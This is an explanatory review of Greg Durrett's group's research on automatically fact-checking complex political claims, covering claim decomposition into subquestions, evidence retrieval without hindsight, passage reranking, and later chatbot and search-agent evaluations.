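# Fact-checking complex real-world claims: the work of Greg Durrett's group

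## Why real claims are hard to check, and what the group set out to do

Researchers in automated fact-checking try to build software that does some or all of a professional fact-checker's work, which is to find evidence about a public statement and decide how far the evidence supports it. The field is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Between 2022 and 2024, a research group led by Greg Durrett, then at the University of Texas at Austin, published a series of papers on a hard version of the problem, checking complex claims. A complex claim makes or implies several assertions, each of which may be true or false. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such claims with the claim that about 60,000 Canadians live undocumented in the United States,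 which a single statistic can settle.

A claim that the group used in two of its papers shows why real claims are hard to check. On September 2, 2021, Melissa Agard, a Democratic state senator in Wisconsin, wrote in a news release that "no other country on the planet witnesses the number of gun deaths" that the United States does, "and it's not even close." Davis (2021) checked the statement for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, in *United States' gun deaths are among highest in the world*, and got a different answer with each way of counting.

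Brazil had the most gun deaths, with 43,200 of roughly 250,000 worldwide, and the United States was second with 37,200. The United States ranked 32nd per capita, with 3.96 deaths from gun violence per 100,000 people in 2019, compared with 36.77 in El Salvador. Davis then compared only 64 high-income countries and territories, and the United States ranked eighth for gun homicides. It ranked first only among those with at least 10 million people. Its rate there was 4.12 per 100,000 and Chile was next at 1.82, so "not even close" is fair for that comparison.

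These figures measure different things. In a country of about 330 million people, 37,200 deaths is a rate of about 11 per 100,000, nearly three times the 3.96 in the per-head ranking. Suicides almost certainly account for most of the gap, since the high-income ranking explicitly excludes them and gives the United States a rate similar to 3.96. Anyone checking Agard's claim therefore has to decide what counts as a gun death, and which countries make a sensible comparison, before looking up any numbers.

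Davis rated the claim "mostly false", partly because Agard had spoken in very general terms without naming a measure. PolitiFact had earlier given the same rating to Beto O'Rourke's claim, made at a Democratic presidential debate, that no other country came close to America's nearly 40,000 gun deaths. The rating is defensible but a poor summary, because a reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether the United States ranks first, second or 32nd, or by what measure. Chen and colleagues make the same complaint about automatic systems, writing that a prediction like "half-true" is "not very useful in isolation" because it is unclear which parts of the claim are true.

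### How PolitiFact reaches a rating

PolitiFact began in 2007 as an election-year project of a Florida newspaper, now the *Tampa Bay Times*, and has belonged directly to the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school, since 2018. Under PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, its journalists look for statements that are verifiable, significant and likely to spread, and do not check opinions. They try to contact the speaker and publish their sources with each article. Under the rules set out by PolitiFact's founder (Adair, 2013), the speaker carries the burden of proof, a panel of at least three editors decides the verdict, and a statement with several parts gets one overall rating.

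That rating comes from a six-point scale. PolitiFact defines the points roughly as follows, here from least to most truthful.

| Position | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pants on fire | Inaccurate, and ridiculous as well |
| 2 | False | Inaccurate |
| 3 | Mostly false (formerly "barely true") | Has some truth in it, but omits critical facts that would change the impression |
| 4 | Half true | Partly accurate, but lacks important details or context |
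| 5 | Mostly true | Accurate, but in need of clarification |
| 6 | True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |

The third label has two names because PolitiFact renamed it without changing its definition. Adair (2011), in *Tweaking the meter*, announced that "mostly false" would replace "barely true" after readers complained that the old name put too much weight on the word "true". Durrett's group still used the old name in its data more than a decade later, so "barely true" in the papers and "mostly false" on the site are the same rating.

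Each article in the group's data also has a "justification paragraph" that summarizes the reasons for the rating. In the article on Agard, this is the closing passage, where Davis reports that the United States leads only among large, rich countries, is a little short of first by raw count, and is far from first per person. The passage contains nearly everything a reader would want to know, but the label omits it. In Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), Adair conceded that reducing a complex fact-check to a rating is subjective, but defended the practice as a service to people who will not read a 1,000-word article.

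### What earlier automatic systems left out

Many early systems were given only the claim. Researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples, on claims that fact-checkers had already rated, and then had it rate new ones. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023) object in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* that such a program mostly picks up on surface patterns in the wording rather than factual errors. Replacing "the United States" with "Brazil" in Agard's sentence makes the claim about raw numbers true, at least according to the figures Davis used, without changing the sentence's style. A classifier that never looks anything up could get both versions right only if it had learned something about the two countries in training.

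Other researchers did supply evidence, but a human fact-checker had already gathered it, and it sometimes included the fact-checker's own justification. For the gun-deaths claim, this would mean giving the program Davis's closing passage and asking for the label. That is a useful test of reading comprehension, but the fact-checker has already found the relevant figures and chosen the comparisons. Some researchers instead let their systems search the web freely, but the searches often found a published fact-check of the same claim, which wouldn't exist yet if a politician had only just made it.

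A third line of work made systems find their own evidence but gave them much easier claims. The best-known example is FEVER, a dataset that James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018. Its claims are short statements that people wrote from Wikipedia, and a system has to use the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages to label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Sriram, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking*, note that claims in such datasets are mostly simple and factual and mention no more than two entities. FEVER is therefore little help with claims in which a politician has picked a true number because it gives a false impression.

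Researchers had also tried to make systems explain their verdicts. Some highlighted the evidence that most influenced the system, some applied logical rules to databases of facts, and some had a model write a paragraph justifying the verdict. Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that even with a well-written paragraph, it is hard to see which parts of the claim are true and how the paragraph relates to the final label. They wanted an intermediate step that a person could inspect, made up of smaller questions that each have their own answer.

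### The terms and the scores

Once a system has those questions, it turns to retrieval, which means finding documents or passages that bear on the claim. For Agard's claim, a good retrieval system would find the news article that ranks the United States 32nd. The system then has to judge entailment. A text entails a statement if the text, when true, establishes the statement. A report that Brazil had 43,200 gun deaths and the United States 37,200 entails that the United States did not have the most, but by itself it does not establish which country had the higher rate per head.

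Accuracy is the share of claims that get exactly the right label, so a system that gives the same label as PolitiFact on 50 of 200 claims has an accuracy of 25 percent.

F1 combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the items a system returned that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the right items that it returned:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose four paragraphs of an article are relevant to a claim, and a system returns five paragraphs, three of them relevant. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is about 0.67. For truth ratings, or veracity labels, the group reports macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels. A system that ignores the rarer labels therefore scores poorly. Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that always guessing the most common label was right 23 percent of the time on their development data. That label has a precision of 0.23,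 a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.37. F1 is zero for the other five labels, so the macro-F1 is 0.06.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of steps between the predicted label and PolitiFact's on the six-point scale:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |predicted position − PolitiFact's position|

where N is the number of claims. The group's later web-search system rated Agard's claim "half true", one step away from "mostly false", so that claim adds an error of 1. Lower is better. Always guessing the most common label gave an MAE of 1.31, and random guessing in proportion to how often each label occurs gave 1.68. Because neighbouring labels are hard to tell apart even for people, Chen and colleagues also report soft accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if it is at most one step off.

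Both measures are forgiving. A program that answered "half true" to everything would get soft credit for three of the six labels. MAE weights every step between labels equally, although the step from "false" to "pants on fire" depends on how ridiculous a claim is, while the step from "mostly false" to "half true" depends on how much of it is true.

### The people and the papers

Durrett was a professor at UT Austin from 2017 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at New York University, where he leads the TAUR Lab (Text Analysis, Understanding, and Reasoning). Eunsol Choi, who was also at UT Austin when the papers came out, co-wrote all three papers on political claims and co-supervised Jifan Chen, the first author of two of them. Much of the team was junior, according to the alumni list at NYU. Chen finished a doctorate in 2023, Ryo Kamoi finished a master's degree the same year, and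 Aniruddh Sriram, who worked on all three political papers and led the last, was an undergraduate. Good Systems, a UT Austin programme on responsible AI, helped pay for all three papers.

The main papers, in order:

- 2022: *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions*, by Chen, Sriram, Choi and Durrett, with ClaimDecomp, a dataset of PolitiFact claims split into yes-no questions.
- 2023: *WiCE*, by Kamoi, Durrett and others, on whether the web pages that Wikipedia cites support its sentences.
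- 2023, with conference publication in 2024: *Complex Claim Verification*, by Chen, Grace Kim, Sriram, Durrett and Choi, on checking claims with web pages that predate them.
- October 2024: *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval*, by Sriram, Fangyuan Xu, Choi and Durrett, on picking out the most useful passages from a web search.
- November 2024: Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, turned to checking text written by language models against source documents.

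### What the group wanted such a system to do

None of the papers on political claims proposes replacing PolitiFact with a machine. In 2022 Chen and colleagues wrote that a verdict can change how people see someone or something, so a system should show which parts of a claim are supported, which are not, and on what evidence. If the system makes a mistake, users can check the evidence and reach their own conclusion. This argument is good when the users are professional fact-checkers, who will look at the evidence anyway, but weaker when they are the general public, if Adair is right that many readers want only the rating.

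The web-search paper is accordingly aimed at fact-checkers. It describes a loop in which the system offers summarised documents and a provisional judgment, and a fact-checker who is not satisfied can see the questions behind the search and run it again until the evidence is good enough. In a video about the Good Systems work, UT Austin (2026) describes a similar aim of making fact-checkers more effective "rather than trying to automate the important decisions".

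In October 2024, Sriram and colleagues stressed that these systems were "not yet ready for deployment" and could not produce reliable fact-checks without a human in the loop. They pointed to their own results, in which the best system gave the right label on ClaimDecomp only 34 percent of the time. They added that not every claim necessarily has a single objective truth, since a judgment may depend on how reliable the primary sources are, among other things.

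The first of these reasons for caution is weaker now, because it concerned the systems of 2024, which used GPT-4 to read the evidence, and much stronger models have since arrived. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 photos from the social network X overnight, and judges the results far beyond what one person in a thousand could do. Caulfield is judging his own tool, and many of the checks drew on earlier fact-checks, but it would be odd to keep citing the 2024 accuracy figures as the limit of what is possible. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on. The second reason applies however good the model is, because even a perfect reader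 of evidence would have to decide whether Agard's claim calls for a raw count or a rate per head.

Durrett's later public descriptions of his research are mostly about a related problem, making language models reliable. The abstract of a February 2025 talk, UChicago CS's *Specializing LLMs for Reliability* (2025), features the factuality system MiniCheck. It doesn't mention political claims or whether fact-checking systems are now ready for use.

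## Splitting a political claim into questions

On January 31, 2021, a Facebook user posted that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had bought $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. Two questions follow directly from the wording: did Pelosi buy the stock on that day, and does the order cover every federal vehicle? The more important question is whether this was improper insider trading, which the post plainly alleges but never mentions.

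In their 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues call a subquestion literal if a person could ask it from the claim's wording alone, and implied if thinking of it takes outside knowledge. The insider-trading question is implied. They built the ClaimDecomp dataset to find out how much of a fact-check depends on such questions, and whether a language model can come up with them. The model receives a claim with its speaker, date and venue, and must write a set of yes-no questions. The answers should be enough to judge the claim, and no two questions should cover the same information.

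### Working backwards from the fact-check

The team started with 6,859 PolitiFact claims. They dropped those with three or fewer verbs, as a rough test of complexity, and those without a justification paragraph. This left 1,494 claims, and the finished dataset has 1,200.

Eight freelancers with experience in literature or politics then reconstructed the fact-checker's reasoning. Each read a claim and its justification paragraph, wrote the yes-no questions the paragraph answers, and marked each answer as yes, no or unknown. If the paragraph didn't address part of the claim, they added a question about it. Their instructions were to write the question the fact-checker probably started with, so "Did unemployment fall over this period?" was better than "Did unemployment fall by 5 percent?" For the Pelosi post, the answer on insider trading was "no". Both literal questions got "unknown", because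 the paragraph reports that the post misrepresented the purchases and the policy but doesn't explain how.

Two people annotated every claim, producing 6,555 subquestions, or about 2.7 per person per claim. Three authors compared the two sets for 50 claims and found that 18.4 percent of the questions had no match in the other person's set. That is good agreement for a task with so many reasonable answers. But both annotators had read the same paragraph, so the agreement mainly shows that they understood PolitiFact's reasoning in the same way. A different fact-checker might have raised other questions.

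### What implied questions require

The authors sorted 285 of the questions by hand and found about two literal questions and one implied question per claim. They then grouped the implied questions by the kind of knowledge needed to think of them.

| Knowledge needed | Share of implied questions | Claim | Implied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 38.8% | The stock market crashed when Obama was elected but rose for Trump | Did Obama cause the crash? |
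| Context | 37.6% | Voting by mail means thousands of people signing ballots "all over the place" | Do mail-in ballots carry a greater risk of fraud? |
| Implicit meaning | 16.5% | Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before Biden's order | Was it improper insider trading? |
| Statistical rigor | 7.1% | No other country has as many gun deaths as the United States | Does the United States also have the highest rate? |

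The categories overlap. The question about Obama could also count as implicit meaning, since the speaker is hinting at a cause. Still, two authors who categorized 50 examples agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Domain knowledge and context together account for about three quarters of the implied questions, so a system that analyses only the sentence itself will miss most of them.

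### Comparison with QABriefs

In 2020, before ClaimDecomp, Angela Fan and colleagues released a similar dataset called QABriefs. Its annotators also read a claim and its fact-check and wrote questions, but Fan's team discouraged yes-no questions, and the questions were often broader than ClaimDecomp's. For an advertisement accusing the Kentucky congressman Andy Barr of taking $36,550 from payday lenders and letting them exploit troops, one QABriefs question is "What are Payday lenders?" The ClaimDecomp annotators asked whether Barr had received the money and whether he had voted to weaken restrictions on the lenders.

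For 42 claims that appear in both datasets, Chen and colleagues showed online workers both sets of questions without answers. Five workers per claim rated how much the answers would help them judge it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (enough to judge accurately). ClaimDecomp's questions averaged 3.60 and QABriefs' averaged 2.88, a statistically significant difference. But the workers never used either set to check a claim, and a yes-no question that restates part of the claim is bound to look useful on this scale. The study supports the narrower point that ClaimDecomp's questions stay closer to the claim.

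### Turning answers into a verdict

With yes-no answers, the simplest way to reach a verdict is to count:

score = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

Chen and colleagues divide scores from 0 to 1 into six equal bands, from "pants on fire" (below 1/6) to "true" (5/6 and above). For the claim about Obama and the stock market, two questions are answered "yes" and two "no", so it scores 2/4 = 0.5, or "half true". PolitiFact rated it "barely true", one step lower.

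Across 50 claims, the rule was off by 1.05 labels on average, compared with 1.31 for always guessing the most common label. It gave the exact label about 29 percent of the time. This is a modest result, given that the people who supplied the answers had read PolitiFact's reasons.

The authors give three explanations:

- Some questions matter more than others, but each counts equally. This is what went wrong with the Obama claim.
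- Some questions are irrelevant. When one of the authors removed these, about 0.3 per claim, the average error fell to 0.73.
- Occasionally a "yes" counts against the claim, for instance when the claim is that someone implied something and the question is "Did person X not imply Y?"

The rule also can't return every rating. With four questions, the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and none of these falls in the "barely true" band, which runs from 1/3 up to but not including 1/2. The rule therefore could not have matched PolitiFact on the Obama claim, whatever the answers. With three questions, which is about the usual number, it can never return "false" or "half true". It also treats "unknown" like "no". The Pelosi post scores 0 and is rated "pants on fire", although PolitiFact wrote that it had "an element of truth", the site's wording for "mostly false".

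### Can a model write the questions?

The questions so far came from people who had seen the fact-check. To test whether a model could write such questions without seeing it, the team trained T5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, on 800 of the claims. They told it how many questions to write, and one author judged how many of the annotators' questions it recovered for 50 new claims.

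| What the model saw | All questions | Literal | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 58% | 74% | 18% |
| Claim and justification paragraph | 81% | 95% | 50% |

These figures are for a version that generated all its questions at once. A version that generated them one at a time did worse because it kept rephrasing the same question.

The sample was small, with only 146 reference questions. Judging by the percentages, only 40 to 45 of these were implied questions, so 18 percent is about eight questions. The test also gave no credit for sensible questions that the annotators hadn't asked. For a claim that voting had caused no significant spike in coronavirus cases in Wisconsin, the model generated a question about whether any other state had seen one, which a fact-checker might want to know. But the gap between literal and implied questions is too large for these limitations to explain.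 Even in an oracle setting, where the model was given the justification paragraph, it missed half of the implied questions.

### Good questions need evidence, and evidence needs good questions

Missing questions matter because a system also uses its questions to look for evidence. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of search within PolitiFact's own articles, which had about 12 paragraphs each. Three linguistics students marked the paragraphs that supported or refuted an answer to each question, usually three or four paragraphs per claim. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, turned every question into a statement and its negation. An entailment model then scored how strongly each paragraph established either one, and the system returned the highest-scoring paragraphs.

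The team tried three entailment models, each named after its training data, and BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Method | Claim alone | Generated questions | Human questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35.2 | 41.0 | 48.8 |
| NQ-NLI | 40.9 | 38.8 | 34.5 |
| DocNLI | 36.9 | 44.7 | 59.6 |
| BM25 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 47.5 |

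Random choice scored 24.9, and the students scored 69.0 on slightly different reference answers. With DocNLI, the best method, splitting the claim clearly raised the score, and using the human questions instead of the generated ones raised it by another 15 points. Splitting lowered the score for NQ-NLI with either set of questions, and for BM25 with the generated ones. The search was also easy because a fact-checker had already collected the evidence in one article and the system knew how many paragraphs to return.

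Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the paper's limitations section that the approach is circular, because good questions help find evidence but writing them often requires some evidence first. One of the human-written questions about Barr was whether service members have any special protection from payday lenders. Someone who has never heard of such protections is unlikely to ask about them, and so won't search for them. Chen and colleagues suggested, but did not build, a system that alternates between searching and writing questions. It would search for background on the claim and the speaker, write questions based on the results, and let a fact-checker add whatever is missing.

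### What later researchers did with the idea

For their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues switched from T5-3B to text-davinci-003, a much larger OpenAI model, and gave it four human-written examples to imitate. In a pilot study they found its questions more diverse and comprehensive, although they published no new recall figures. For Agard's gun-deaths claim, the model's ten questions included whether the United States has the highest rate and how it compares with countries of similar economic and political stability. PolitiFact's article relied on much the same comparisons. The list also included some unnecessary questions, such as whether gun deaths make up a large share of all American deaths.

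Other groups applied question-writing to larger collections. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) pairs 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations with questions and answers based on web evidence. *QUANTEMP* (Venktesh, Anand and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, prompted with examples from ClaimDecomp, to split numerical claims from a set of 15,514 into questions. Verdicts based on evidence found through the questions had a macro-F1 of 57.1, compared with 52.5 for evidence found with the claim alone. The gain was largest for claims that compare quantities, where the score rose from 40.7 to 53.6.

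A follow-up dataset, QuanTemp++, again uses the fact-checkers' justifications. Venktesh, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, gave GPT-3.5 both the claim and the published justification and asked it for the search queries a fact-checker would have needed. After filtering, nearly seven queries per claim remained. The top ten results from these queries contained 54 percent of the relevant evidence, compared with 32 percent for ClaimDecomp-style questions, which did no better than the claim alone.

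That comparison favors the justification-based queries, because the benchmark treats the pages they brought up as the right answers. More usefully, the team trained a small model to imitate those queries from the claim alone. It found 31 percent, so learning the style of a fact-checker's searches did not make up for lacking the fact-checker's knowledge. Venktesh and colleagues conclude, much as Chen and colleagues had in 2022, that systems should alternate between asking questions and searching. They also warn that better evidence improved the verdicts only slightly. Even the justification-based queries raised macro-F1 from 55.3 to 58.9.

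Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, built a version of that loop. One model asks a question, another answers it from the evidence, and the first sees the answer before deciding what to ask next, for up to ten rounds. Compared with writing all the questions at once, this raised scores on two sets of Wikipedia-based claims with both of the language models tested. On LIAR-RAW, a set of political claims, scores fell with both models, from 0.33 to 0.29 and from 0.36 to 0.25. However, the two methods differed in more than when the questions were written, because the all-at-once version had three attempts and took a majority vote. The researchers also supplied the evidence, so the loop did not include a search. Allowing open questions alongside yes-no ones helped on LIAR-RAW in every pairing, which counts against ClaimDecomp's decision to use only yes-no questions.

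Meanwhile, the questions are no longer treated as essential in some systems. *AVeriTeC* became the basis of a shared task, in which teams compete on the same data. By 2025 the organisers had made question generation optional, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025).

### Newer tests of unprompted questions

Two more recent tests come close to measuring whether newer models can generate implied questions, but neither uses ClaimDecomp's claims, so neither gives a figure comparable to T5-3B's 18 percent.

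Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, asked 11 models for questions that expose hidden assumptions in passages from debates and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers had labelled a large set of reference questions by whether the answer could undermine an argument in the passage. About 57 percent of the questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on average, were useful. It relied heavily on one template, asking what evidence supports a claim, and did well mainly because it chose the right claims to ask about. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had only a short prompt, so newer ones would probably do better.

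The other test is DRAGUN, part of an annual American evaluation of search systems called TREC. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, describe how assessors researched 30 news articles and wrote up to ten questions that a careful reader should ask about each. Competing systems then wrote ten questions for each article. Individual systems missed many of the assessors' questions, but for most articles the entries together covered a large share of them. Zhang and colleagues infer that current systems can generate most of the right questions, and that each finds a different part of the set. This is plausible, but the 37 entries supplied 370 questions per article, so some matches are likely luck. Some of the assessors' questions were also routine ones about the publisher, such as "What is The Verge?", which are much easier to think of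 than whether a stock purchase was insider trading. One participant, Alwasiak (2026), in *From Questions to Trust Reports*, described his own system's questions as of "moderate quality with room for improvement".

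## Finding evidence on the web without hindsight

In October 2016, James Quintero said at the SXSW Eco conference that when San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags, emergency-room visits for salmonella and related illnesses spiked. When Chen and colleagues searched Bing for evidence, one result was a newspaper article from the following month, which cited PolitiFact and rated the claim "mostly false". A system that reads this article can give the right label without checking the claim itself, but the article didn't exist when Quintero spoke.

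Their 2023 paper measures how well a system does without such help. The system may not use fact-checking sites or pages published after the claim. The date limit alone would let some fact-checks through, because politicians repeat one another's claims. For example, PolitiFact had already checked O'Rourke's version of the gun-deaths claim when Agard made hers.

### From claim to verdict in five stages

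1. Text-davinci-003 writes ten yes-no questions about the claim. For Quintero's claim, they include whether San Francisco banned the bags at all and whether the ban directly caused the illnesses.
2. The system searches Bing with each question and keeps up to ten pages per question that satisfy both restrictions. This gives about 67 pages per claim, of which it can read about 45. Paywalls, PDF files and anti-scraping measures block the rest.
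3. It cuts the pages into overlapping pieces of 30 words and uses BM25 to find the ten that best match the questions. It then adds 150 words of context on each side, merges pieces that overlap, and keeps the four best extracts.
4. Text-davinci-003 summarises each extract separately, keeping to what bears on the claim.
5. DeBERTa-large, a smaller language model that the team trained on 800 ClaimDecomp claims, reads the claim and the summaries and chooses one of PolitiFact's six labels.

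The team had first asked text-davinci-003 for one summary of all the documents, but it often added its own verdicts, which were unreliable. ChatGPT did worse than the trained classifier at choosing the final label.

The system rated Agard's gun-deaths claim "half true" instead of "mostly false". One of the four summaries gives the same rate as PolitiFact's article, 3.96 deaths per 100,000 people. Another gives the American rate as 4.43 and a third as 11.8, with no explanation of the difference. The 11.8 figure probably includes suicides.

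None of the four summaries gives the number of gun deaths in any country, so none mentions that Brazil had more than the United States. A person who read them still correctly answered "no" when asked whether the United States has the highest number, but that answer doesn't follow from rates alone. Reviewers judged all four summaries faithful to their sources. The problem was that the system had not found the most relevant number.

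### How much of the accuracy is hindsight

The team tested the system on 200 claims held out from training. Even the open search excluded PolitiFact, because the correct labels come from that site. Mean error is in steps on the six-point scale.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 25.5% | 1.12 |
| Claim and open search | 49.0% | 0.68 |
| Claim and search without fact-checking sites | 33.5% | 0.95 |
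| Claim and search of earlier pages only | 33.5% | 0.98 |
| Claim and search with both restrictions | 33.0% | 0.99 |
| Claim and PolitiFact's justification | 57.5% | 0.50 |

Either restriction lowers accuracy by about 15 points, and adding the other makes almost no difference. Open search probably works largely by finding fact-checks published after the claim, since each restriction removes most of them. If later news reports and statistics were the main source of help, blocking only the fact-checking sites would have left accuracy high. Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They also found that 24.4 percent of the pages in MultiFC, an older dataset that stores the top ten Google results for each claim, came from fact-checking sites.

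With both restrictions, the search still improves on the claim alone by 7.5 points, or 15 of 200 claims. The gain is statistically significant, but it was only 3.5 points on the 200 development claims, so its true size is uncertain.

In the last row, an oracle setting, the classifier received PolitiFact's own reasons without the sentence that states the rating. It matched PolitiFact's rating on fewer than 60 percent of claims and was within one step of it on 93 percent. Even a perfect search would therefore not have brought this classifier close to perfect accuracy.

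### Which stages matter

Splitting the claim into questions improved accuracy considerably. When the team searched Bing with the claim itself, accuracy fell to 24.5 percent, slightly below the score with no evidence. Ten searches presumably return more pages than one, which may account for part of the difference. The smaller number of searches may also explain why ClaimDecomp's human-written questions, about three per claim, gave only 27.5 percent.

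The choice of passages mattered less. Using PolitiFact's justification as the query instead of the generated questions made no significant difference, probably because the system adds so much surrounding text to each match. Skipping the summaries lowered accuracy to 29.0 percent. The raw extracts were too long for the classifier to process in full, and it may also have failed to identify what was relevant.

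Bing's results also change over time. When the team repeated the searches two months later, the two sets of pages overlapped by only 30 percent. Accuracy with the new results was 29.5 percent, which is not a significant change, but the changing results make exact replication impossible.

### What people could learn from the summaries

Chen and colleagues also paid online workers to examine the summaries for 50 claims. The researchers compared two prompts, one with instructions only and one with four hand-written summaries to imitate. With the examples, 82.5 percent of the 200 summaries were faithful to the source, compared with 66.0 percent without them. Of the summaries produced with examples, 8.5 percent had a major error and 2.5 percent were completely wrong. Agreement among the workers was fairly low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.30), often because they differed over how serious an error was.

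The team also checked the unfaithful summaries for verdicts the model remembered from its training, and found none. This check matters because a date limit on the search doesn't exclude fact-checks the model saw in training.

Missing evidence was a bigger problem in the summaries than invented evidence. Other workers tried to answer ClaimDecomp's questions from the summaries. With the more faithful set, they fully answered 42.9 percent of 161 questions and partly answered another 21.1 percent. But for 36 of the 50 claims, there was at least one question they could not answer, and for six of those claims they could not answer any. Among the other 14 claims, only one had a summary with a major error.

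Some of the missing information appeared on the web only in fact-checks, for instance because a journalist had to phone or email someone to get it. In other cases the system had not generated the right question, or had generated one that made little sense without the claim.

### Training a system to choose better passages

Sriram and colleagues worked on the third stage in 2024, because systems often found a good page but then picked the wrong passage. In one of their examples, the question is how REGN-COV2, a Covid-19 antibody treatment, was developed. The claim being checked is that the treatment contains fetal tissue, so the useful passage is about how the developers used mice. Other passages can be about the same drug and share many words with the question without helping to check the claim.

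Their system, the Contrastive Fact-Checking Reranker (CFR), starts from Contriever, a model that converts a query and a passage into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The query is the claim together with one question. In training, the model receives a passage that helps to answer the question and several that don't, and adjusts itself to increase

p = exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))

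Here s⁺ is the query's similarity to the helpful passage, each s⁻ is its similarity to an unhelpful one, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. As s⁺ rises above the s⁻ values, p approaches 1. The unhelpful passages come from BM25's top results, so they look relevant and the model can't succeed by matching words.

To decide which passages are helpful, the team used the questions and human-written answers in *AVeriTeC*. GPT-4 labelled each passage as relevant or not. It also answered the question from each passage, and another program scored how closely that answer matched the human one. CFR combines the labels and the scores, with about 5.6 helpful and 8.4 unhelpful passages per question.

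Training instead on the articles that *AVeriTeC*'s annotators had chosen gave worse results. The system reached the right verdict on 53 percent of 200 test examples, compared with 54 percent for Contriever without extra training and 60 percent for CFR. Sriram and colleagues suggest that the human evidence was too hard to learn from, because it shared few words with the question and often depended on background knowledge, such as a connection to someone the claim never mentions. The labels were probably also a problem, since each question had only one passage labeled helpful, and any relevant passage from another article could count as unhelpful.

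The gain from 54 to 60 percent makes CFR look better than it is. A standard version of Contriever, trained on a general collection of search queries called MS MARCO and no fact-checking data, reached 59 percent, only about two examples behind CFR. CFR's top passage was rated relevant 62 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for Contriever, but GPT-4 made those ratings with the same prompt that had produced much of CFR's training data. On ClaimDecomp, both systems gave the right label 34 percent of the time. A reranker also can't choose a page that the first search missed.

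### Chatbots and PolitiFact's own answers

By 2025, several commercial chatbots could search the web. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. The models chose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answered "not enough information". Without search, the standard models' macro-F1 was about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason at length did little better, and one did worse.

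DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the average combines very different results for different companies' models. Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, while Google's Gemini models did worse with it and hardly ever cited a page. The OpenAI models had no restrictions on what they could read, and about 45 percent of their answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim they were checking. Much of their improvement therefore probably comes from the hindsight that Chen and colleagues had tried to remove.

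In a second test, the models received summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. Macro-F1 rose by 233 percent on average. The best result was 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center.

But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the system retrieved six summaries per claim, the one for that exact claim was among them 98 percent of the time, so the model was nearly always given the answer. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information rather than reasoning. The experiment can't establish that, because copying a label takes almost no reasoning. Leaving out the verdicts would have been a better test. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 and got a macro-F1 of 0.58, although with a much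 weaker model.

A database like this would still be useful for claims that politicians recycle. If someone had searched it for Agard's claim in 2021, the fact-check of O'Rourke's claim would have been a good starting point. Such a database helps much less with new claims, and the study did not test breaking news.

### Search agents in 2026

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. More recent systems often work as agents, which read the results of one search before deciding what to look for next. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave several agents up to 30 searches and page visits per claim, under both of the 2023 restrictions. The tools also rejected any page without a clear date.

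The best of these agents was right on 75.4 percent of 500 claims from *AVeriTeC*. It was Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers had trained for fact-checking, partly on other *AVeriTeC* claims. Before that training, it scored 57.8 percent with the same tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 53.4 percent from memory and 77.0 percent with its own web search. But Wang and colleagues describe the block on fact-checking sites only for the agents that used their tools, so GPT-5.4's search may have returned published verdicts.

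These numbers are not comparable with the 33 percent on ClaimDecomp. *AVeriTeC* has four labels instead of six, and about 57 percent of its training claims are refuted, so a system can do fairly well by rejecting most claims. The trained agent's macro-F1 was only 52.2, so it still struggled with some of the rarer labels. The dataset also has a hindsight problem. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that AVeriTeC excludes only the article each claim came from, so other fact-checks of the same claim can remain.

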